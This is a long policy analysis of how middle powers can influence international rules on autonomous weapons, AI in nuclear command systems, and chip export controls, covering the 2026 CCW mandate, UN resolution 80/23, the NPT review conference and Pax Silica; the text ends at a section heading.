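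Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. He defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, also praised it but conceded that it could be seen as falling short, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Red Cross regretted that the parties had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Before the conference, it had advised governments to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol, arguing that such a mandate would waste resources.

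Thöni has a point if one compares the new mandate with the previous one. Until 2026 the experts had to write elements of an instrument, and now they have to write the instrument itself and take a position on its legal status. The date also favours supporters of a treaty, because the mandate kept Peru's proposal of 2028, while the American plan would have run until about 2031. Schialer was hardly a neutral chair, since Peru had co-sponsored a draft protocol in 2023, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. His timetable was the main part of his proposal to survive, and he could present it as a compromise because he had asked for two years when the seven countries wanted one.

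The bloc achieved less despite its size. It gave Schialer a clear majority early in the week and forced the United States and Russia to oppose a popular proposal, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. The bloc's members might have gained more by threatening to leave and negotiate elsewhere, but they had no agreed plan for doing so, and their concessions on Friday night showed that they preferred a weak mandate to none.

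Vague wording kept everyone in the talks from 2023 to 2026, but it also let governments put off resolving their disagreement over a binding treaty. The new mandate lets them put it off for another two years.

### A treaty negotiated elsewhere

Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Løvold concluded afterwards that governments serious about rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW.

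Supporters of a treaty could ask the General Assembly to convene a conference that decides by majority vote. The Assembly has got around a veto before, with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on that treaty at a UN conference in March 2013. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly a few days later, and the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Russia, China and India abstained, but China joined the treaty in 2020. An Assembly conference would be open to all 193 members, which would give the result more legitimacy but also let opponents attend and slow the work.

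Alternatively, a few governments could hold their own conference and limit voting to supporters, as they did on landmines. They would have to pay for it themselves and would probably attract fewer undecided governments.

Passing a resolution in the General Assembly would be easier than getting states to join the resulting treaty, because only five states voted against negotiations in October. But many of the 163 supporters voted for talks inside the CCW, which includes the main military powers, and might hesitate to join a treaty without those powers. Pakistan, for example, proposed elements of a legal instrument in 2024 and told the November conference that the conference's decision would determine whether the CCW remained credible. But it would probably stay out of a treaty if India did, as both countries have stayed out of the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions.

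The seven sponsors would probably join, as would most of Latin America and many African and Pacific states. The five that voted no would stay out, and India, Türkiye, Japan and South Korea probably would too. That would leave out most of the countries that build advanced military drones.

Supporters argue that the treaty could still affect those countries. A Red Cross adviser quoted in the Chinese commentary said that treaties such as the landmine ban set a norm that even non-members hesitate to break. Because the consensus route now offers so little, a coalition acting alone also needs to cover a smaller share of the weapons to achieve more, as in the earlier bargaining example. The weapons are spreading, too. Activists told the Associated Press that armies have already used drones that can choose and strike targets on their own, though not yet widely, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous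 Warfare Command in October.

Enforcement would be harder than it was for mines, because a drone steered by a person and one that picks its own target may differ only in a software setting. A government could deny breaking the norm, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise, so stigma would probably restrain armies less.

Armies also have a strong practical reason to want autonomous weapons. Ukraine and Russia have both learned in combat that jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and that a drone that can finish the attack by itself still reaches its target.

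The new mandate makes a separate treaty harder to start before 2028. In 1996 the CCW had finished its work on mines, so supporters of a ban had nothing left to wait for. Now a hesitant government can say it wants to see the experts' text first. The seven sponsors could still go to the First Committee in October 2027 and ask for a conference, particularly if Russia blocks the drafting too.

### Which NATO members would face a conflict

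Belgium and Norway would face the conflict most directly. Belgium is the only NATO member among the seven sponsors, and Norway asked in October for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". Both rely on the United States, which voted against negotiations. If they joined a treaty, they would need to know whether their officers could plan operations in which American forces used prohibited weapons, and whether the United States could store such weapons on their territory or move them through it.

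The cluster munitions treaty, which more than twenty NATO countries have joined, lets its members take part in military operations with states that have not joined. Members still may not use cluster munitions themselves, or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is theirs alone. A similar clause would make a treaty on autonomous weapons easier for those NATO countries to sign, but the treaty would then tolerate some of the conduct it condemns.

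Much would depend on what the treaty prohibited. Many NATO navies and air defence units have missile defences that can fire automatically, because a person would react too slowly to incoming missiles. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit both autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). A treaty limited to those two groups could still allow most missile defences.

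France and Germany would have a harder decision. Both accept that some autonomous weapons should be illegal, but in November they avoided committing to a binding protocol. A treaty without them would not cover two of Europe's largest arms producers. If they joined, Britain would be under more pressure to follow, as it was on cluster munitions in 2008.

Poland and the Baltic states would probably refuse to join a treaty for the same reason they left the landmine treaty. Türkiye would probably refuse too. NATO could still function with such a division, since its members already differ over mines and cluster munitions, but its planners would have to track which country's forces may use which weapons.

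## What can middle powers do about AI and the spread or use of nuclear weapons?

A majority of UN members voted for a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, but no nuclear-armed state did. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, after a campaign led by Mexico. France and Britain voted against it, although both already promise human control. Most other NATO members rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, which limits what they will support.

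### The treaty's bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five commit to pursuing disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

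The NPT does not regulate how the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises command their weapons. States without nuclear weapons argue that, until disarmament happens, the five should at least reduce the risk of launching by mistake. But they have little leverage if the five refuse. Germany or Japan could in theory leave the treaty, but both would be less safe if more of their neighbours had nuclear weapons.

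### Where AI enters

A nuclear command system includes the sensors that detect an attack, the people and computers that assess it, and the links that carry an order to the forces. AI could affect several of these parts.

The oldest worry is a false warning. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve more missiles.

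Suppose, in a made-up example, that a warning system assesses its data 1,000 times a day and wrongly reports an attack once in a million assessments. It would raise a false alarm about every 2.7 years:

1,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 365) ≈ 2.7

Now suppose officers wait for a second, independent sensor, which wrongly confirms one false alarm in a hundred. They would face a confirmed false alarm only about every 270 years. But if one AI model combines the data from both sensors before an officer sees it, a single error by the model could look like two sensors agreeing. The interval could then fall back towards 2.7 years, even if each sensor worked as well as before.

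RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* adds that developers have little real data to train or test such a model, so it may do well in simulations but fail in a crisis. An enemy could also tamper with the training data to make the system ignore certain threats. Officers under pressure may trust a computer's advice too much because it seems objective.

AI could also shorten the time a leader has to make a decision. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, warned of this at a forum in New York in November 2026. He also acknowledged that AI might identify threats more accurately. A faster assessment could in principle give a leader more time to think, but only if the military did not use the time saved to respond sooner.

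Using AI for targeting creates a different danger. Nuclear-armed states hide missiles on submarines and trucks so that some would survive a first strike. If an enemy's AI became good at finding them, a government might fear losing its weapons and fire early. A promise to keep humans in control of launch would not prevent this, because it could happen even if neither side used AI in its nuclear command system.

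AI could also help inspectors, for example by searching satellite images and camera footage for signs of undeclared nuclear work. The same technology might help a government engineer a bomb, but the government would still need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make in secret.

### What nuclear-armed states have promised

Several nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control, but their statements cover different things. The wording of the first, second and last rows below comes from UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Indian position follows Ballawar's description in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (2026).

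| Who | What humans should control |
|---|---|
| United States and China, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| France and Britain | "All actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" |
| India, 2026 | Human judgement at the core of nuclear decision-making |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | The whole command, control and communications system |

The American and Chinese statement is the narrowest because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A model could conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a response, and a president with two minutes left could still count as having made the decision. The French and British wording also covers the information that reaches the leader and the steps that carry out an order. The United States had already joined France and Britain in using that wording at the 2022 NPT conference. Russia has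 made no comparable public commitment.

None of these promises includes a way to check compliance. The leaders who made them also gave up very little, since few presidents would want to hand this decision to another person or a machine.

### The nuclear wording in the REAIM texts

The Blueprint for Action from South Korea's 2024 summit on military AI called for human control and involvement in actions critical to decisions on nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States could accept wording they already used, but China refused to endorse the document, mainly because of this passage.

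Two months later, President Xi Jinping accepted the narrower phrase in his joint statement with President Biden. China may have objected to the wider scope of the Seoul wording. It may also have preferred to agree on this with the United States alone, because a summit text would have given dozens of other governments a reason to ask how China was keeping its promise.

The Dutch government's expert commission proposed a binding rule on human control. Washington and Beijing had already said something close to this, so the proposal mainly added legal force. The 2026 summit document in Spain contained neither that rule nor the milder wording from Seoul. RSIS attributes this to the reluctance of nuclear-armed states. That explains why there was no binding rule, but not why the Seoul wording disappeared, since France has nuclear weapons and endorsed both summit documents. The organisers may have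 dropped the wording in the hope that China would sign, but China did not sign.

### Resolution 80/23

Mexico took the subject to the General Assembly's First Committee in October 2025, submitting a draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Ten more countries later sponsored it, including Brazil, Chile, Indonesia and Ireland (United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025)). Nine of the sixteen sponsors were Latin American and none belonged to NATO. Foreign powers had tested nuclear weapons in what are now Kazakhstan and Kiribati.

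The non-binding resolution "demands" human control over nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that AI will not start a decision to use the weapons on its own, and to voluntarily tell other governments how they carry out those policies.

The Assembly voted on it on 1 December, the same day as the Dutch and South Korean text on military AI and a resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. These are the totals in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025):

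| Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Human control over nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| The treaty banning nuclear weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 |

Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against human control over nuclear command, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

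The opponents gave different reasons. According to RSIS, Russia said that nuclear-weapon states should discuss the issue among themselves first. The three Western powers complained that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China argued similarly. Pakistan objected that the text missed other risks from combining AI and nuclear weapons, which was reasonable because AI could also create risks by improving targeting.

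Mexico had already softened the text to win support. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the draft had lost much of its ambition while nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland also voted in favour and welcomed the revisions, but thought the text could have covered more fully how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan praised Mexico's efforts but abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

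The softer text may therefore have gained some votes from states in the middle, but it gained none from nuclear-armed states. The resolution put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for 2026, so Mexico could test the Western objection then by adding a sentence on AI's benefits to a new text. If France and Britain still voted no, their real objection would probably be to the Assembly dealing with nuclear command at all.

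### Allies under nuclear protection

None of NATO's 29 members without nuclear weapons voted against resolution 80/23. It got almost the same number of votes in favour as the resolution on the ban treaty, which NATO opposes, so most of these members probably abstained. The two resolutions did not have exactly the same supporters, though. Switzerland, which is outside NATO, supported the resolution on human control but abstained on the one on the ban treaty.

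These countries depend on "extended deterrence", the promise that the United States would defend its allies with nuclear weapons if necessary. Some also take part in nuclear sharing. Outside estimates put roughly 100 American nuclear bombs at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye. American troops guard the bombs in peacetime, but in a war, German, Italian, Dutch or Belgian pilots could drop them if the American president gave permission. Canada has hosted no nuclear weapons since 1984, but it belongs to NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, as does every member except France.

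NATO argues that nuclear sharing is compatible with the NPT because the United States keeps custody of the bombs. Many non-aligned states disagree because the treaty forbids non-nuclear countries from receiving control of nuclear weapons "directly or indirectly".

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans its members from possessing or hosting nuclear weapons. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands would have to send back the American bombs they host to comply. Canada hosts none, but the treaty also forbids members to encourage others to possess nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with Canada's reliance on its allies' weapons. NATO's members have collectively rejected the treaty, saying it ignores the security threats they face.

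Domestic politics has sometimes tested this position. The Dutch parliament pressed its government to attend the ban treaty negotiations in 2017, and the Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part. It then cast the only vote against the treaty. Germany observed the first two meetings of the treaty's members, in 2022 and 2023, but did not attend the third, in 2025.

At a conference that ended on 4 December 2026, the treaty's 75 members called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, and Japan did not attend either. Melissa Parke, who heads the main campaign for the treaty, said the meeting had still affected nuclear powers. Her examples were a British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a wider French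 compensation law for test victims, neither of which concerns how those countries command their weapons.

Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Canada could support human control more easily in a text that left out the ban treaty and nuclear sharing. They could also use NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, to which Mexico does not belong, to ask the United States and Britain to make their 2022 promise of human control an alliance policy. Either could refuse, but would have to explain to its allies why it no longer accepted its own promise.

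### The 2026 review conference

The parties to the NPT met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty. These conferences decide by consensus, and this one failed, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022.

The first draft of the NPT review conference's final document called for human control over nuclear weapons and for measures against the risks of new technologies, including interference with command systems. The fourth revision contained neither, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It kept only an invitation to discuss the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

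According to an InDepthNews opinion article, only Russia had opposed the wording on AI in nuclear command in earlier drafts. If so, Russia's objection alone was enough to remove a commitment that the other four nuclear-weapon states had already made in some form. On disarmament more widely, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five states worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft.

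Several middle powers in Western Europe also worked hard to defend nuclear sharing against criticism, siding with the United States on that subject. A passage expressing concern about new sharing arrangements was removed from the draft.

The majority did save one important passage when the United States tried to remove support for the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. These governments were defending wording that earlier review conferences had accepted. The wording on human control was new to the NPT, so its supporters could not accuse Russia of going back on an agreed text.

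The conference failed over a dispute about Iran instead. The final draft said Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected that sentence and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on a passage faulting Iran. The conference's Vietnamese president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the text forward for adoption.

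Even if Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, the document would have contained nothing on human control. Supporters of a rule on human control lost more from the failure of another proposal in the draft, which would have set aside time at the next review conference, in 2031, to question nuclear-weapon states about their national reports. That would have been a natural occasion to ask about AI. The United States tried to save this proposal as a separate decision, with Japan's support, but Russia and China objected.

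### The exemption for India

Having a veto did not help small states much when they tried to hold out against a nuclear deal in 2008. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an informal group of countries that agrees on limits to nuclear exports, somewhat as governments now try to agree on limits to AI chip exports. It decides by consensus, so each member has a veto. The group was formed after India used imported civilian technology to make the bomb it tested in 1974. Its rules barred most nuclear sales to countries that, like India, did not let inspectors into all their nuclear facilities.

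The United States wanted an exemption for India, which it saw as a future partner against China. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland demanded conditions. They argued that trade should stop if India tested another weapon, and that suppliers should not sell India equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, since both processes can produce material for bombs.

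The holdouts blocked agreement at a meeting in Vienna in August. American officials then pressed their governments directly, including through telephone calls from President Bush. On 5 September India's foreign minister repeated India's voluntary promise not to test, and the next day all 45 members approved the exemption. It did not automatically end trade if India tested, nor did it ban sales of the sensitive equipment.

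The holdouts gave way after about two weeks because they were defending a principle against a government that cared much more about the result. Türkiye later did better over Sweden's entry into NATO because it wanted things that Washington could supply. The holdouts of 2008 had no comparable request, and larger middle powers did not support them. France, for example, wanted to sell India reactors and signed a nuclear agreement with it that month.

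They did get something in 2011, when the group allowed sales of enrichment and reprocessing equipment only to countries in the NPT, which excluded India. When India applied to join the group in 2016, China opposed it and, unlike Ireland and New Zealand earlier, did not give in to American pressure. A small state that wants to block an AI agreement for long would therefore need a large partner or a demand that the other side can meet.

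### The Iran talks

Britain, France and Germany have had more influence on Iran's nuclear programme than any other middle powers, but they could not sustain an agreement against American opposition. They began talks in 2003, when the United States would not negotiate with Iran directly, and Iran temporarily suspended uranium enrichment. The talks broke down in 2005, partly because the Europeans could not offer the American security guarantees and sanctions relief that Iran wanted.

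The United States, Russia and China joined the effort in 2006, and the EU's foreign policy chief coordinated it. In 2012 the EU imposed an oil embargo, which the Europeans could offer to lift in exchange for concessions. In the final agreement of July 2015, Iran accepted extensive inspections and strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions, including on foreign companies that did business with Iran. The European governments stayed in the agreement and created a payment channel called INSTEX to protect trade, but it handled only one transaction. European companies could not risk losing access to the American market and the dollar. Iran then gradually exceeded the agreement's limits on uranium enrichment.

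One clause of the 2015 agreement still gave the Europeans real power. Any remaining participant could complain to the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking its promises. UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, as they could in most Security Council business, because the sanctions would return if the Council did nothing.

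Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, two months after Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China called the move invalid, and Iran restricted inspections further. The Europeans had carried out their strongest threat without getting a new agreement. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. By October 2026 the IAEA had reported Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association.

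An agreement on AI could contain a similar clause, under which a member would lose certain benefits after a complaint unless the others voted to continue them. This would stop one friendly government from protecting a country that broke the rules. But every major power would have to accept the clause at the start, as the United States, Russia and China did in 2015, and the other members would have to be able to take the benefits away.

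Inspections like those in Iran would be harder to copy. Inspectors there could measure how enriched a uranium sample was. To verify human control of nuclear weapons, they would have to examine warning software and launch procedures. Every nuclear-armed state keeps these secret because an enemy could use the details to disable its forces.

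## Does control of chips and equipment give middle powers leverage, or does dependence cancel it?

Middle powers control several stages of chip production that the United States could not replace for years. So far they have used this control mainly to restrict sales to China, usually at American request. No middle power is known to have threatened to withhold equipment from the United States to win an agreement on AI. Dependence on the United States discourages such a threat, because an American order can cut off AI services within hours, as in June 2026, while most middle-power restrictions would take months to hurt. But dependence does not completely cancel the leverage. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls and so kept more say over their companies' exports than South Korea did.

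### Who could withhold what

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain held by so few suppliers that one state can restrict everyone else's access. The best-known one in AI is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Japanese companies make most of the photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals these machines need, and nearly all the equipment that coats silicon wafers with them. In South Korea, SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI chip and feeds it data.

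American companies design most AI processors, run the largest cloud services and build the most capable models. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced processors, but Taiwan has no seat in NATO, the G7, the G20, the EU or the UN.

The times in this table are rough estimates based on how customers use each product:

| State | What it could withhold | When customers would feel it | Main cost to the state |
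|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | New lithography machines | After a year or more | ASML's sales, and its supply of American parts |
| Netherlands | Spare parts and maintenance | Weeks to months | The same, plus customers' trust |
| Japan | Photoresists and other materials | Weeks to months, as stocks run out | Sales lost to new competitors |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Weeks to months | Income from its largest export industry |
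| United States | AI processors | Months, as new data centres fall behind | Its chip designers' sales |
| United States | Cloud services and models | Hours to days | Customers' trust |

Halting deliveries of new lithography machines works slowly because chip plants can keep using the machines they have. It is also hard to limit the harm to one country. Most advanced chips for American companies come from Taiwan, so a Dutch restriction meant to hurt the United States would have to cover sales to Taiwanese plants, which also supply Europe.

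In July 2019, Japan used a chokepoint against another middle power by tightening licensing for photoresists and two other chipmaking materials sold to South Korea. The move followed a ruling by South Korea's supreme court that Japanese companies must compensate wartime forced labourers, though Japan gave security as its reason. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their plants running with stockpiles and other suppliers, and the South Korean government paid local companies to develop replacements. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after a new South Korean president offered to compensate the labourers through a Korean fund. Japan got something it wanted, but only after almost four years and a change of government in Seoul, and its exporters of hydrogen fluoride, one of the three materials, lost much of their South Korean business.

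### Export controls without Russia's consent

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main international body for controls on military and dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. It began in 1996 and has 42 members, including the United States, Russia, India and most of Europe, but not China. The members agree by consensus on lists of goods that each should control. Each government then decides under its own law whether to license a particular sale, and no member can veto another's decision.

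Russia can therefore stop an addition to the lists, and it has blocked many since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Other members responded by adding the blocked items to their national lists. Spain did so in 2023, and by the end of 2024 Britain, France, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States had followed. The new entries included quantum computers and technology for the newest type of transistor. In September 2025 the European Commission also added such items to the EU's common list.

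The governments shifted forums without creating a new one. They stayed in the Wassenaar Arrangement and kept its existing lists, but agreed on additions elsewhere. This avoided Russia's veto, but they also lost the protection of their own vetoes. The Netherlands could have refused an American proposal in a meeting of the arrangement's 42 states, but outside the arrangement it had to deal with American requests directly, and the United States could reward or punish its answer. In September 2024, an American rule rewarded countries with equivalent controls by waiving licence requirements for many exports of these items to them.

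### The Dutch and Japanese controls

EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list when the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered one in 2018. American officials lobbied the Dutch government to stop the sale. The Dutch let ASML's export licence expire in 2019 and have not allowed an EUV machine to go to China since.

The larger dispute concerned older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. These can also produce fairly advanced chips, though more slowly and with more waste. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. American manufacturers complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors could take the lost sales, and Washington pressed both governments to follow. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 and never published it.

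Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in March 2023, and they took effect in July. The Dutch government announced controls on the more capable deep ultraviolet machines at the end of June, and they took effect in September. Neither government named China in its rules, although China was the main market affected. Within days of the Dutch announcement, China said it would require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. China is by far the largest producer of both metals.

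The Dutch later extended their controls to two older ASML machines in September 2024 and to some equipment for measuring and inspecting chips in April 2025. ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export any of these machines outside the EU, but it can still sell simpler models without one. American officials have also pressed for limits on maintaining machines already in China, which would hurt Chinese chipmakers faster than a ban on new machines.

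The controls put a large share of revenue at risk. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 and more than 40 percent of sales at Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip equipment, in the year to March 2024. Both companies still kept growing, partly because Chinese customers bought large amounts of the equipment that could still be legally sold to them.

The Dutch government said it had acted on its own assessment of the security risks. That may be true of the controls on EUV machines, which make chips useful to any modern army. But the later controls followed American measures so closely in timing and scope that the Netherlands would probably not have adopted all of them without pressure.

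### The American rule on foreign goods

The United States could press hard because its export law applies to some goods that never enter the country. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad needs an American licence for certain destinations if its maker used specified American technology or software, or a plant that depends on them. A separate rule covers foreign goods with American parts, usually when those parts make up more than 25 percent of the value, though the government can lower that threshold to zero. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), these rules cover some semiconductor equipment made outside the United States. A company that ignores them risks fines and the loss of American supplies. ASML would find it very hard to survive that loss because it makes the light source for its EUV machines in California.

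In October 2023 Washington brought two older ASML machines under American licensing by setting the threshold for American content at zero. When the Dutch added the same machines to their own control list a year later, ASML could again apply to The Hague for export licences. In December 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment made abroad but exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries. South Korea was not exempted, and the same package restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory made in South Korea.

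These cases suggest that control of chips and equipment gives middle powers some leverage. The Netherlands and Japan did not change the main American aim of keeping China from making advanced chips. But the United States wanted their cooperation, because national controls are easier to enforce than a claim of jurisdiction over foreign companies. It was willing to leave licensing to governments that had adopted similar rules. South Korea had comparable industrial strength but no such controls, and American law then applied to its companies directly.

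### Pax Silica

The United States began Pax Silica in December 2025 to turn cooperation of this kind into a standing coalition. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel as the seven founding signatories. The Netherlands took part in the first discussions but did not sign, according to Fortune (2025). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates became the eighth and ninth members. India signed on 20 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that relations with Washington were improving after a difficult year.

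The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, covers the AI supply chain from energy and minerals to chips and models, but creates no legal duties. Signatories "intend" to strengthen cooperation, "encourage" partnerships and understand the importance of enforcing one another's controls on sensitive technology. Its most valuable promise for a middle power is to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. Britain and Japan had both signed the declaration, but the American order against Anthropic in June 2026 still applied to their users.

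The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, while that order was still in force. France had at first opposed joining, and Brookings cites the disagreement as an example of European fragmentation. France has not publicly explained its opposition in detail, but it fits Macron's wider view, quoted by Chatham House, that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage". The European Commission argued almost the reverse in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), saying that international cooperation would contribute to Europe's technological sovereignty. It also hoped for stronger supply chains and new business.

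Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina signed at the same Washington summit, according to IANS' *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). They were among ten new signatories that week. By September, Brookings counted 24 signatories, one fewer than ITIF had counted in August. Both think tanks distinguish these from the 35 countries that signed the AI Opportunity Statement, a looser American text, in June. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes that text as a commitment to favour growth over strict regulation of AI.

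Pax Silica has produced more plans than spending so far. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), a small website's review of the public records, could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had paid out. In August the department invited bids for a cargo verification system worth up to $50 million, beginning in Panama.

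The coalition took a firmer step on 15 November 2026, when ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on two groups of assets to protect: technologies whose theft or transfer would give an adversary a military or economic advantage, and infrastructure such as ports, power grids and data networks. They also called for stronger enforcement of national controls and proposed five working groups.

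No EU country signed Pax Silica's most detailed text on protecting technology. The Netherlands, which licenses ASML's exports, is therefore not a signatory. All ten countries that signed had joined Pax Silica by February, so the United States may have invited only the earliest members. The Netherlands can now wait to see what the working groups ask of members before it accepts anything, and the United States still has an incentive to bring it in.

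### China's organisation and the draft letter

China offers governments a different coalition. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a year earlier. It had 38 members by mid-August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). China argues for the organization on the grounds of "digital sovereignty", each country's right to choose how it develops AI.

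President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries and new centres for applying AI, to be set up with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN (Prokerala, *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics*, 2026). Chinese companies also give away models that anyone can download and run. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the American restrictions of June disrupted foreign companies and governments and made such models more appealing. But officials from several countries told Capelouto they did not fully trust Chinese models either. Tanzania, whose national fibre network Chinese companies built, is developing a system that local firms can use with either American or Chinese models.

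Kazakhstan joined both coalitions, signing the Pax Silica declaration in June and then the agreement on China's organisation. It appeals to Washington more for its minerals than for chips. It mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). A company there also plans to produce 15 tonnes of gallium a year, which would slightly reduce dependence on China.

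Kazakhstan's double membership alarmed American officials. On 14 August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026), the draft included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". In it, the department called signing the Pax Silica declaration "a commitment" that was incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China.

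There is no public evidence that Washington sent the letter. The draft had no date, and the State Department refused to comment on leaked documents. Kazakhstan was still the only country in both groups on 13 September, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*. The United States has also invited Kazakhstan to the G20 summit in Miami, so the country does not seem to have faced visible consequences. Kazakhstan has long had a policy of dealing with all the large powers around it, and its uranium gives Washington a reason to tolerate this.

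China reacted to the San Francisco Declaration more openly. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the ten signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the supply chain.

The draft's wording may matter more to Japan and Germany than to Kazakhstan. Brookings points out that "duplicative initiatives" could include a group of middle powers building AI capacity together, even if the group had nothing to do with China. A leaked draft is weak evidence of policy, but that possibility may be enough to make a cautious ally ask Washington before joining one.

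### Using the chokepoints

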